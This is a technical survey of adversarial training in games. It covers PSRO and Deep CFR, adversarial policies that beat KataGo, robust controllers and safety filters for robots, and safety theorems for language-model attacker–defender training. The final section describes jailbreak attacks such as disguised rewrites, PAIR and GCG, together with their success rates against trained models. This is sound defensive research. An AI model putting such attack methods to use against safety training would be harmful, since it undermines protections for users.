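Double oracle, which uses exact best responses, reaches an equilibrium in any finite game. PSRO replaces each exact best response with a full run of reinforcement learning. If a run finds nothing better than the existing policies, either the population has reached equilibrium or the training has failed, and the run's output doesn't show which.

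Deep CFR (Brown et al., 2019) trains a network to predict the regrets that ordinary CFR would store in a table. The regret bound for ordinary CFR assumes exact regrets. In *BluffJAX* (2026), Deep CFR almost converged on Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but did poorly on Leduc.

Some later versions learn only from sampled games and correct for the sampling by dividing payoffs by the probability of the sampled actions. If eight sampled moves each had probability 1/4, the correction multiplies the payoff by 65,536. A network has trouble learning from such noisy targets. ESCHER, a 2023 method, avoids the correction but has to collect its data with uniformly random play, which rarely reaches situations that arise only after a series of good moves.

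DeepNash, the Stratego program, uses regularised Nash dynamics, so it doesn't need to average its policies over training. Stratego is far too large for an exact measurement of exploitability, so the evidence for DeepNash comes mainly from matches.

### Do ordinary policy gradients do better?

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradients had done badly in games with hidden information because they were poorly tuned. Many researchers had believed that these methods fail because self-play can cycle. PPO works much like magnetic mirror descent if its objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions.

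They compared three policy-gradient methods (magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a relative of PPO called PPG) with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and regularised Nash dynamics. The games were:

| Game | Information sets | Game states |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 6.07 million | 19.1 billion |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 million | 19.9 billion |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion |
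| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 52.4 million | 1.31 billion |

The follow-up paper *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) gives the size of Liar's Dice. In the board games, players can't see each other's pieces. A player who tries to move onto an occupied cell must choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

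For each combination of game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs wouldn't distort the comparison. Together, the two stages took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

None of the other four methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods, which did about equally well. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics came close or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any of the board games. PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of Dark Hex, where the first player can force a win, but most of its policies were very exploitable:

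| Game | PSRO exploitability, best 10% of settings | PSRO exploitability, median setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 or less | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 or less | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 or less | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 or less | 0.99 |

An exploitability of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game in either role. Allowing 20 times as many games to train each new policy made the results worse, probably because fewer policies then fit into the 10 million steps.

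The policy-gradient agents were not close to equilibrium either. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained opponents against magnetic mirror descent agents and found exploitability of at least about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The table-based form of CFR reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games, so the deep agents were at least about 200 times as exploitable. CFR had an advantage because it went through the whole game in every iteration, while the deep agents learned from sampled games.

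The strength of the entropy bonus made a large difference. The best average results came from coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. These low defaults may explain why PPO did badly in earlier comparisons. The results also fit the theory, in which a stronger bonus helps the current policy settle, though too strong a bonus makes it more exploitable.

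The comparison has limits, which Rudolph and colleagues discuss. Four of the five games involve placing hidden pieces on a nine-cell board, with no chance involved. The study included only one version each of NFSP and PSRO, although PSRO has many variants. Early tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps. Rudolph and colleagues say their results support the case for policy gradients but don't establish it.

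### Later results

Fan and Farina retested policy gradients on three of the five games: Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games. Their tuned baselines did better than the original study's, and their new method's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of any of those baselines.

The improvement comes from reducing noise. PPO estimates an action's value partly from how the rest of the sampled game turned out. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both of the first player's actions are worth 0, but each game ends in 1 or −1 depending on what the opponent played, so every estimate is off by 1, even when the exact value of every position is known. In a one-player problem, this noise fades as the policy becomes more deterministic, but an equilibrium policy may have to keep mixing. Fan and Farina average over the possible later actions, using a network's estimate of each one's value.

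This isn't an independent replication, because Farina co-wrote both papers and the second didn't retest NFSP, PSRO or ESCHER. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports that its method had lower exploitability than the earlier PSRO methods it was compared with, but none of its card and dice games are among the five that Rudolph and colleagues used.

Ding used a trained PPO opponent to test policies from several methods, including PSRO and league training, in which an agent plays against a varied pool of earlier agents. The opponent won more than half its games against every policy. Against agents produced by training two PPO learners together, it won 96% of games on one side and 91% on the other. Ding concludes that none of the policies is close to equilibrium. That follows for win rates above 90%, but a rate just above 50% would show only a small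 weakness.

The theory of policy gradients has improved too. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a policy-gradient method gets close to a regularised equilibrium at some point during self-play, though not necessarily at the end. Fan and Farina note that PPO and their own method have no general convergence theorem when the policy is a neural network.

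### Deep versions of Shapley's method

*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) combines Shapley's matrix games with a neural network for games in which players move simultaneously but can see the whole state. The program searches a tree of future positions, using the network to estimate the values of positions at the edge of the search. It approximately solves the matrix game at each position, with a bonus for pairs of actions it has rarely tried. It then trains the network to predict the search's policies and the results of the games.

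The two test games were a pursuit between two vehicles and a game in which one satellite tries to keep another in view. In the pursuit game, the defender's payoff against a best-responding attacker rose during training, while the attacker's payoff against a best-responding defender stayed roughly constant. Searching more before each move reduced exploitability further in both games, even though search had already generated the training data.

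Becker and Sunberg also prove that if the network's values are wrong by at most $E$, searching $D$ steps ahead reduces the error at the current position to at most $\gamma^D E$. With $\gamma=0.95$, searching ten steps ahead lowers the bound by about 40%. The proof assumes that the program examines every pair of actions and solves every matrix game exactly, which the practical algorithm doesn't do. The bound applies to the estimated value of the current position and doesn't directly limit a policy's exploitability over a whole game, because errors at successive moves can add up.

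*Deep SOR Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game* (Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar, 2025) speeds up minimax Q-learning by making each update overshoot its usual target. The convergence proof covers only values that are linear in known features, so it doesn't apply to the neural networks used in the experiments.

### How KataGo lost

Go has no hidden information, so a player doesn't need to randomize to play perfectly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

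Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. Those predictions would have been wrong for KataGo, so the adversary's search queried KataGo's network instead, without access to its weights. The adversary first trained against early versions of KataGo that did little or no search, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

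The first successful adversary led KataGo to pass too early. The adversary was then ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo was trained on, so it won by passing as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and leave it open to capture.

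| Adversary's method | KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | None | 100% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | Original | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. If the players take each colour equally often, a 95.7% win rate against KataGo means its exploitability is at least 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The ring-capture attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and co-authors, who used a similar method to beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when it didn't search and 65% when it searched 800 positions.

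### Why a strong player can be easy to exploit

The adversaries that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. A single rating per player can't represent this cycle, because a higher rating is supposed to mean a better chance against everyone. Wang and colleagues' results show that an extremely skilled player can be part of such a cycle, although they note an earlier argument that cycles should become rarer among highly skilled Go players.

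Self-play improves a program mainly in the positions it reaches while playing itself. Suppose a program mishandles a type of position that occurs in one in a million self-play games. Fixing the mistake would raise its self-play win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training gives it only a very weak signal to do so. But an opponent that can steer the game into that position wins every time. Freihaut and colleagues' guessing game is a small example of the same problem. More search helps KataGo, but the search relies on the same network to evaluate positions.

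High exploitability is also less surprising in Go than in poker. In a game without chance, hidden information or draws, one side can always force a win. If a program playing that side always makes the same move in the same position, it either beats every opponent or loses to some fixed sequence of moves, so its exploitability on that side is either zero or the maximum. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is out of reach.

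The compute needed to find a weakness is more informative than its existence. The early-pass adversary took 20.4 days of training on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The ring-capture adversary took less than 14%. Neither adversary came close to playing Go well, so they didn't beat KataGo by being better all-round players.

Wang and colleagues reported that training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested further defences, but newly trained adversaries beat those too. A defence that stops every known adversary may still fail against a new one.

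## Do adversarially trained controllers keep machines safe?

Gusts of wind, uneven ground and modeling errors can push a robot off course, so engineers treat these disturbances as an opposing player and train the controller against it. Safety here means never entering a failure state, which is stricter than the cost limit in a constrained Markov game. A controller, like KataGo, can beat every opponent it met in training and still be easy to exploit. The strongest guarantees for robots come from a separate check that runs while the robot operates.

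### The safety game

At each step the controller picks an input $u$, the disturbance picks $d$ from a bounded set, and the state $x$ changes to $f(x,u,d)$. A margin function $g(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, is negative exactly in the failure states. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, define the payoff as the smallest margin along the trajectory,

$$J=\min_{t} g(x_t) ,$$

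which the controller tries to maximise and the disturbance to minimise. The value of this game satisfies the Isaacs equation,

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u\min_d V(f(x,u,d))\Big\} .$$

The disturbance responds to the control input, so the controller is like the first mover in a Stackelberg game. Some control policy avoids failure forever from $x$, whatever the disturbance does, if and only if $V(x)\ge0$.

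Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 8 m/s. Each second it travels a distance equal to its current speed. Its brakes then take up to 3 m/s off the speed, and a tailwind adds up to 1 m/s. In the worst case the car covers 8, 6, 4 and 2 metres before it stops, a total of 20. The value is therefore 5 from 25 metres away and −2 from 18 metres. Without the wind the car needs only 15 metres, so 18 would be enough.

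For a system this simple, a computer can solve the equation on a grid of states. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five state variables, so larger systems need neural networks. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables give $10^{10}$ states, and the 36 variables of a four-legged robot would give $10^{72}$.

### Discounting can change the sign

The Isaacs equation is a poor target for learning because it isn't a contraction and can have many solutions. If a robot can stand still forever with a margin of 5, the equation for that state is $V=\min\{5,V\}$, which every number up to 5 satisfies. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which Fisac and co-authors introduced in 2019 for a single player. With a disturbance added, it becomes

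$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_u\min_d V(f(x,u,d))\Big\} .$$

This is a contraction with a unique solution, which is 5 for the standing robot. The discount factor $\gamma$ acts as the probability that the episode continues. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original value.

For any smaller $\gamma$, the sign can be wrong. From 18 metres, the car crashes in the worst case, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted value is 1.7, because the larger, earlier margins also count. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is −1.6, which has the correct sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the value in this way, and proposes an operator designed to preserve the zero boundary. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different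 payoff, which rewards only the first safe arrival in a set of base states. With this payoff and a fixed policy, discounting changes the size of the value but not which states have a positive value. A positive value means only that safe arrival has a positive probability.

### Alternating training can destabilise a system

Training against a disturbance became popular before these safety payoffs did. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary that applied forces to them. The payoff was the robot's ordinary reward. The two players took turns, each improving its policy while the other's stayed fixed. In five environments, including a walking robot and an inverted pendulum, they reported more stable training and better performance when test conditions differed from training.

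Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that taking turns can fail even in a system with one state variable and exact gradients. The controller's input is $-K$ times the state and the disturbance's is $-L$ times the state. In their example, each step multiplies the state by

$$a=2.7+0.45K+0.15L ,$$

so the system is stable if $a$ is between −1 and 1. Starting from a state of 1, the controller's total cost is

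$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-a^2} .$$

The last term in the numerator charges the disturbance for the force it uses.

With $K=-4.6$, a disturbance that follows its gradient makes the system unstable, even though $a$ is 0.63 without a disturbance and the controller looks like a reasonable starting point. This happens because the cost grows without limit as $L$ approaches about 2.47, where $a$ reaches 1 and the numerator of the cost is still 9.5.

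With $K=-6.6$, if a disturbance were strong enough to destabilise the system, the penalty on its force would exceed its gain. Its best response is $L\approx-2.56$, which leaves the system stable. But training fails if the controller then optimises fully against this fixed disturbance. The penalty on the disturbance's force is subtracted from the controller's cost, and that force grows with the state. Near $K=-2.92$, this penalty exceeds the other terms in the cost, so the controller can lower its total cost without limit by moving towards instability.

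Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule works, in which the algorithm computes the disturbance's exact best response before each small controller step. The controller then takes a natural gradient step, which rescales the gradient according to how the states vary. The starting controller must be robustly stabilising, meaning that the worst disturbance is well defined and the system remains stable under it. If the step size is also small enough, every later controller is robustly stabilising too, and after $N$ steps the error is of order $1/N$.

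An engineer can check the starting condition with the H-infinity norm, which measures how much the system can amplify a disturbance. The norm must be below 1 under the paper's scaling. In the example, it is about 1.33 for $K=-4.6$ and 0.95 for $K=-6.6$. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the first controller's $K$ to lower the norm, after which even single alternating steps converged in simulation. They left a proof that this adjustment always works to later research, and the convergence theorem covers only linear systems with quadratic costs.

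Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to attack it is easier than learning to control it. Training against an adversary that is too strong can then make the controller less robust.

### ISAACS and MAGICS

ISAACS trains three networks in simulation: a controller, a disturbance and a critic, which estimates the safety value $Q(x,u,d)$ of each pair of inputs. It also plays different versions of the policies against each other and ranks them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, use the same three roles. After a simulated step to $x'$, their critic moves its estimate towards

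$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x')+\gamma\min\{g(x'),\,Q(x',u',d')\} ,$$

where $u'$ and $d'$ are the inputs that the current policies choose next. If the new margin is 2, the critic's estimate for the next step is −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the target is −0.97. The controller changes its weights to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance changes its weights to lower it, each with an entropy bonus.

By Wang and colleagues' account, ISAACS updates the networks in turn, each along its own gradient. MAGICS makes two changes. The disturbance takes larger steps than the controller, so that it stays close to a best response, and the critic allows for how both policies will react when its estimates change. If $L$ is now the critic's loss and $\omega$ its weights, the critic follows

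$$\nabla_\omega L-h_1^\top H^{-1}h_2 .$$

Here $h_2$ measures how the loss depends on the two players' weights, and the second-derivative matrices $h_1$ and $H$ determine how those weights would shift. With soft actor-critic, the learning method used on the robot, each gradient step with these terms required about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Approximating $H$ reduced that to 1.8 times.

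Wang and colleagues proved that training converges with probability one to a strict form of local minimax point under these conditions:

- such a point exists, and training starts close enough to it;
- the ratio of the disturbance's learning rate to the controller's is above a threshold that depends on the game;
- the critic's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the players';
- the gradients are smooth, their noise averages to zero, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

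Nobody can check the first condition before training. It also fails if the disturbance is a ReLU network with active hidden units, because the stationary points are then degenerate. The theorem doesn't cover the bias from approximating $H$, or attacks very different from the disturbance found in training.

The simulated tests used two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and running with a two-legged "cheetah". Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with a version that kept the unequal learning rates but used an ordinary critic gradient, and with a baseline in which all learning rates were equal. Each controller played against the disturbances from all three methods. The table gives its worst average result, with A2C and SAC standing for two underlying learning methods:

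| Task | MAGICS | Ordinary critic gradient | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum win rate, A2C | 67.4% | 36.4% | 53.0% |
| Pendulum win rate, SAC | 63.3% | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| Cheetah reward, A2C | 968 | 285 | 336 |
| Cheetah reward, SAC | 1,444 | 1,207 | 990 |

MAGICS has the best worst-case result in every row, though it beats the baseline by only three percentage points on the pendulum with SAC. Unequal learning rates alone did worse than the baseline in three of the four rows. A pendulum controller that loses a third of its games is still far from safe, and each worst case is taken over only three disturbances.

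Wang and colleagues trained controllers for a four-legged Unitree Go-2 robot against simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged on the real robot from different angles. The MAGICS controller kept the robot up for the full 25 seconds under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, while the robot fell under a smaller peak force with the ISAACS controller. The MAGICS result is encouraging because the forces went well beyond those in training. But a person's pulls vary from one run to the next and aren't chosen to find the robot's weakest point, so the test is weak evidence about the worst case.

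### Checking each action before taking it

A learned controller can support a guarantee without being proved correct itself. Hsu and colleagues use it as a fallback inside a safety filter, a program that checks what another controller wants to do. The other controller, called the task policy, pursues the robot's goal and may ignore safety. For each action it proposes, the filter does the following:

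1. It simulates the action followed by the learned fallback policy, which gives a reference path.
2. It computes a region around each point of the path that contains every state the allowed disturbances could lead to, while a tracking controller steers the robot back towards the path.
3. It enlarges these regions by the robot's own size and checks them for collisions.

If the regions are clear, the robot takes the proposed action. If not, it follows the fallback plan that the filter certified earlier. As long as the first plan was sound, the robot always has a certified plan. A poor fallback policy makes the filter reject more actions, but can't make it certify an unsafe action. For the guarantee to last indefinitely, each plan must also end in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as a standstill.

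In the car example, the worst disturbance is always the strongest tailwind, so one simulation is enough. Suppose the car is 35 metres from the wall at 8 m/s and the task policy chooses to coast. After a second the car would be 27 metres away, at up to 9 m/s, and would need 25 metres to stop, so the filter allows coasting. If the task policy chooses to coast again, the car would be 18 metres away after another second, at up to 10 m/s, and would need 30 metres to stop. The filter brakes instead, and the car stops at least 2 metres from the wall.

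In a simulated race car with five state variables, Hsu and colleagues' filter had no safety violations against a worst-case disturbance computed on a grid. The filter was moderately more cautious than the optimal solution. Using the learned model directly usually worked but led to some violations.

The guarantee holds only if every real transition matches $f(x,u,d)$ for some disturbance in the allowed set, the filter receives the true current state, and the margin function covers every kind of failure. If the tailwind can actually add 2 m/s, the car needs 45 metres to stop from 9 m/s, and the certified plan ends in a crash. A larger disturbance set protects against this but makes the filter more restrictive. Allowing for 2 m/s raises the stopping distance at 8 m/s from 20 metres to 36, and with 3 m/s no distance is enough to guarantee that the car can stop.

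### Attempts at certified neural filters

Computing regions that contain every possible outcome is difficult for a robot with many joints. A filter that needs less computation lets the task policy act whenever the learned value predicts that the next state will be safe, and otherwise switches to the fallback. Its guarantee holds only if the learned value is correct, especially near the boundary, where the filter intervenes at the last moment.

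Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, make the intervention more gradual. Their filter picks the input closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

$$\min_d Q(x,u,d)\ \ge\ \beta(V(x)) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the safety value must remain after one step. With $\beta(r)=0.9r$, for example, a value of 5 can't fall below 4.5 in a single step. They proved that if $Q$ and $V$ are exact, such an input always exists inside the safe set and the system never leaves that set. With neural networks, a trained disturbance policy replaces the minimum over $d$, and the theorem no longer applies directly.

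They tested the filters on a simulated Go-2 robot with disturbance forces of up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the gradual filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. Even if the trials were independent, 50 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The gradual filter also had an accurate model of the attacker, because the attacker used the same disturbance policy that the filter used for its predictions.

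Oh and colleagues suggest two ways to recover some of the guarantee. One is conformal prediction, which uses held-out trials to calibrate the learned values statistically. The other is to simulate the fallback policy against the learned disturbance before each action. This can reveal an unsafe action, but an action that passes could still be unsafe under a stronger disturbance, whereas Hsu and colleagues' regions account for every allowed disturbance.

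When the simulator is itself a neural network, its errors may have no known bound. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a safety filter inside a learned simulator and stops each simulated run when it reaches states unlike the training data. This keeps the filter from learning from unreliable predictions, but the filter gets no training in those states, and a real disturbance could still push the robot into them.

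## What do safety theorems for language-model games establish?

A robot's safety filter can predict where an action might lead because it has a model of the physics. No comparable model predicts the harm that a language model's answer could do, so developers rely more on training against an opponent. In attacker–defender training, one model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and another learns to answer safely. In debate, two models argue about the answer to a question and a human judges the result. Researchers have proved safety theorems about both games, but these apply only at or near an equilibrium, and one of them allows more unsafe answers than its wording suggests.

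### The Self-RedTeam theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request as a jailbreak, a prompt disguised to get past the defender's safety training. The defender answers, and a separate judge model scores the exchange.

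The theorem covers a simplified version of this game. The attacker picks a prompt $a$ and the defender picks an answer $b$. The defender's reward $r(a,b)$ is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A refusal counts as safe and gets 0. The attacker receives $-r(a,b)$. According to the theorem, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

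The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would limit the defender's payoff to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so it also limits the defender's payoff to −1. But the defender could then earn at least 0 by refusing everything. No player can gain by switching strategies at an equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

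This is the security guarantee applied to one game. The defender can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. An equilibrium defender guarantees at least that value against any attacker.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Using a single network for both roles adds a difficulty, because the proof relies on changing the defender's policy while the attacker's stays fixed, and a change to shared weights usually changes both. Training can therefore stop at a point where the defender would gain if its policy could change alone.

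### One unsafe answer in two

Language models usually sample their answers at random, and the proof only partly covers this case. It rules out prompts on which the defender's reward is −1, which for a random policy means prompts that get an unsafe answer every time. For other prompts, the security guarantee bounds only the expected reward. If unsafe answers earn −1 and good answers earn 1, an expected reward of 0 allows half the answers to be unsafe.

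This can happen at an exact equilibrium. Suppose the attacker has only two prompts:

| Prompt | Refusal | Best safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a weapon recipe | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Question about household chemicals | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, the attacker always asks for the weapon recipe. The defender always refuses that request, but its strategy for the question about household chemicals is to answer helpfully half the time and unsafely the other half. The attacker earns 0 with either prompt, so it can't gain by switching. The defender can't gain by changing its strategy either, because the attacker never asks about chemicals. But a user who does ask gets an unsafe answer half the time.

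### A version for imperfect training

Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so a more useful theorem would start from a duality gap of $e$. The defender's exploitability is then at most $e$, and because the value of the game is at least 0, its expected reward on every prompt is at least $-e$. Suppose a safe answer to a particular prompt earns at most $s$, and the defender answers that prompt unsafely with probability $q$. Then

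$$(1-q)\,s-q\ \ge\ -e ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ \le\ \frac{s+e}{1+s} .$$

The limit on unsafe answers depends heavily on $s$:

| Most a safe answer can earn | Gap 0 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |

The guarantee is strong for prompts where refusing is the defender's best option, but weak where a helpful answer could earn a high reward, because occasional good answers can offset the penalty for unsafe ones. A larger penalty would reduce the problem. With a penalty of 99 instead of 1, a gap of zero allows at most one unsafe answer in 100.

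The guarantee is stronger for a defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its reward on each prompt is either −1 or at least 0, so any gap below 1 means that all its answers are safe. An unsafe answer to even one prompt makes the gap at least 1.

### Is refusing everything still allowed?

The proof requires a fallback policy that never earns less than 0, and refusing everything is such a policy. But a model that refuses everything is useless, so Self-RedTeam also gives the attacker benign requests to disguise as harmful ones, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the practical game as one with constraints on both players, including that the defender must not refuse benign queries. They write that the theorem still applies word for word.

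The constraint removes the policy that the proof relies on, so the proof needs another fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one safely. Such a defender exists if the policy is a table with an entry for every prompt and each prompt is clearly harmful or clearly benign. For a neural network, the proof must also assume that such a defender exists, which is close to assuming what the training was supposed to achieve.

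The proof can survive if refusing a benign query costs something but isn't forbidden. MAGIC, a related method from Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, gives the defender 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. It then adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on whether the defender was right to refuse. The totals are:

| Defender's answer | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
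| Safe answer without refusing | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Refusing everything now earns at least 0.5, and every unsafe answer still earns less than 0, so the fallback works. It would stop working if the penalty for a wrong refusal were larger than the reward for a safe answer.

### A guarantee for every sampled answer

Wen and colleagues point out that the Self-RedTeam theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They replace the Nash equilibrium with a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out the equilibrium with the household chemicals, because the defender averages 0 on that prompt when it could earn 1.

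The proof considers one prompt at a time. The defender's highest possible average reward equals the reward of the best single answer. Sometimes giving a worse answer would lower the average, so a defender that achieves the highest average gives only answers that earn the maximum reward. A refusal earns at least 0, so the maximum is also at least 0, and every answer the defender might give is therefore safe.

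An ordinary language model cannot meet this condition exactly because its final layer gives every possible word a positive probability. Every unsafe answer therefore has some chance of appearing unless the developer removes unlikely words during sampling. An approximate version of the condition still limits how often unsafe answers appear. Suppose unsafe answers earn −1 and the defender's average reward on every prompt is within $e$ of the best possible. Each unsafe answer earns at least 1 less than the best answer, so the total probability of unsafe answers is at most $e$. With $e=0.01$, the defender answers any given prompt unsafely at most 1% of the time, compared with 50.5% under the weaker equilibrium condition.

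The stronger result requires much more of training, because the defender must respond almost perfectly to every prompt the attacker doesn't send, even though it isn't trained directly on those prompts. A small duality gap doesn't establish this, since the gap was zero in the household-chemicals example.

The condition on the defender also doesn't involve the attacker. A defender trained without any attacker would be just as safe if it had learned the best answer to every prompt. In practice, the attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

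### Are the two sides really opposed?

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the game between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This is much easier than getting the defender to give harmful instructions, and training against such attacks teaches the defender little about jailbreaks.

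Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for making the defender comply with a harmful request or decline a benign one. The attacker and defender are separate networks because Paulus and colleagues consider any model that can write harmful attacks unsafe to use as a defender. A judge model compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, and training penalizes both players for moving away from their original models.

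Because the payoffs are no longer opposed, the security guarantee doesn't apply. An attacker who only wants to disable the defender is outside the game, and an equilibrium gives no protection against it. Paulus and colleagues prove instead that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium when policies are stored in a table. The best defender gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{R(a,b)/\beta} ,$$

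where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward implied by the judge's comparisons and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which was 0.1 in their experiments. Suppose the original model answers a prompt unsafely half the time, and the judge prefers the safe answer in 60% of comparisons. The unsafe share then falls to about 1.7% at equilibrium. If the judge can't tell the two answers apart, it stays at 50%.

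In the uniqueness argument, the best defender does not depend on the attacker. That defender can respond to the original request and its category, whereas a deployed model receives only the rewritten prompt. If an attacker could turn a harmful and a benign request into the same text, the best answer would depend on how often the text came from each. AdvGame tries to prevent this by penalising rewrites that change the meaning of the request.

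### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and evaluated Self-RedTeam on 14 safety benchmarks. They report up to 95% fewer successful attacks on models that already had safety training. The largest reductions are for plain harmful requests, which rarely worked to begin with. On one set of these, the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the reduction ranged from 38% to 68% across the four models with previous safety training.

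All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, and of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompt after reading the target's replies. The last column gives the share of benign but suspicious-looking requests that the trained model answered:

| Method | WildJailbreak, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Benign requests answered |
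|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4%, 48.9% | 30.5%, 18.5% | 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1%, 19.8% | 44.4%, 25.3% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6%, 8.5% | 45.0%, 7.2% | 94.4% |

The "before" figures for the same model differ by up to 17 percentage points, partly because each group used a different judge. The MAGIC and AdvGame papers also report testing Self-RedTeam with their own judges, with WildJailbreak success rates of 44.2% and 41.1%, respectively. Both newer methods did better than Self-RedTeam in these tests, which their own developers ran.

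AdvGame had a worse side effect on a Llama model, where the share of benign requests answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. It was also weaker against GCG, an attack that uses the target model's gradients to find a string of characters that gets past its defences. GCG still succeeded on 25.3% of harmful requests with the Qwen model. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to stop attacks in readable language, not attacks like GCG.

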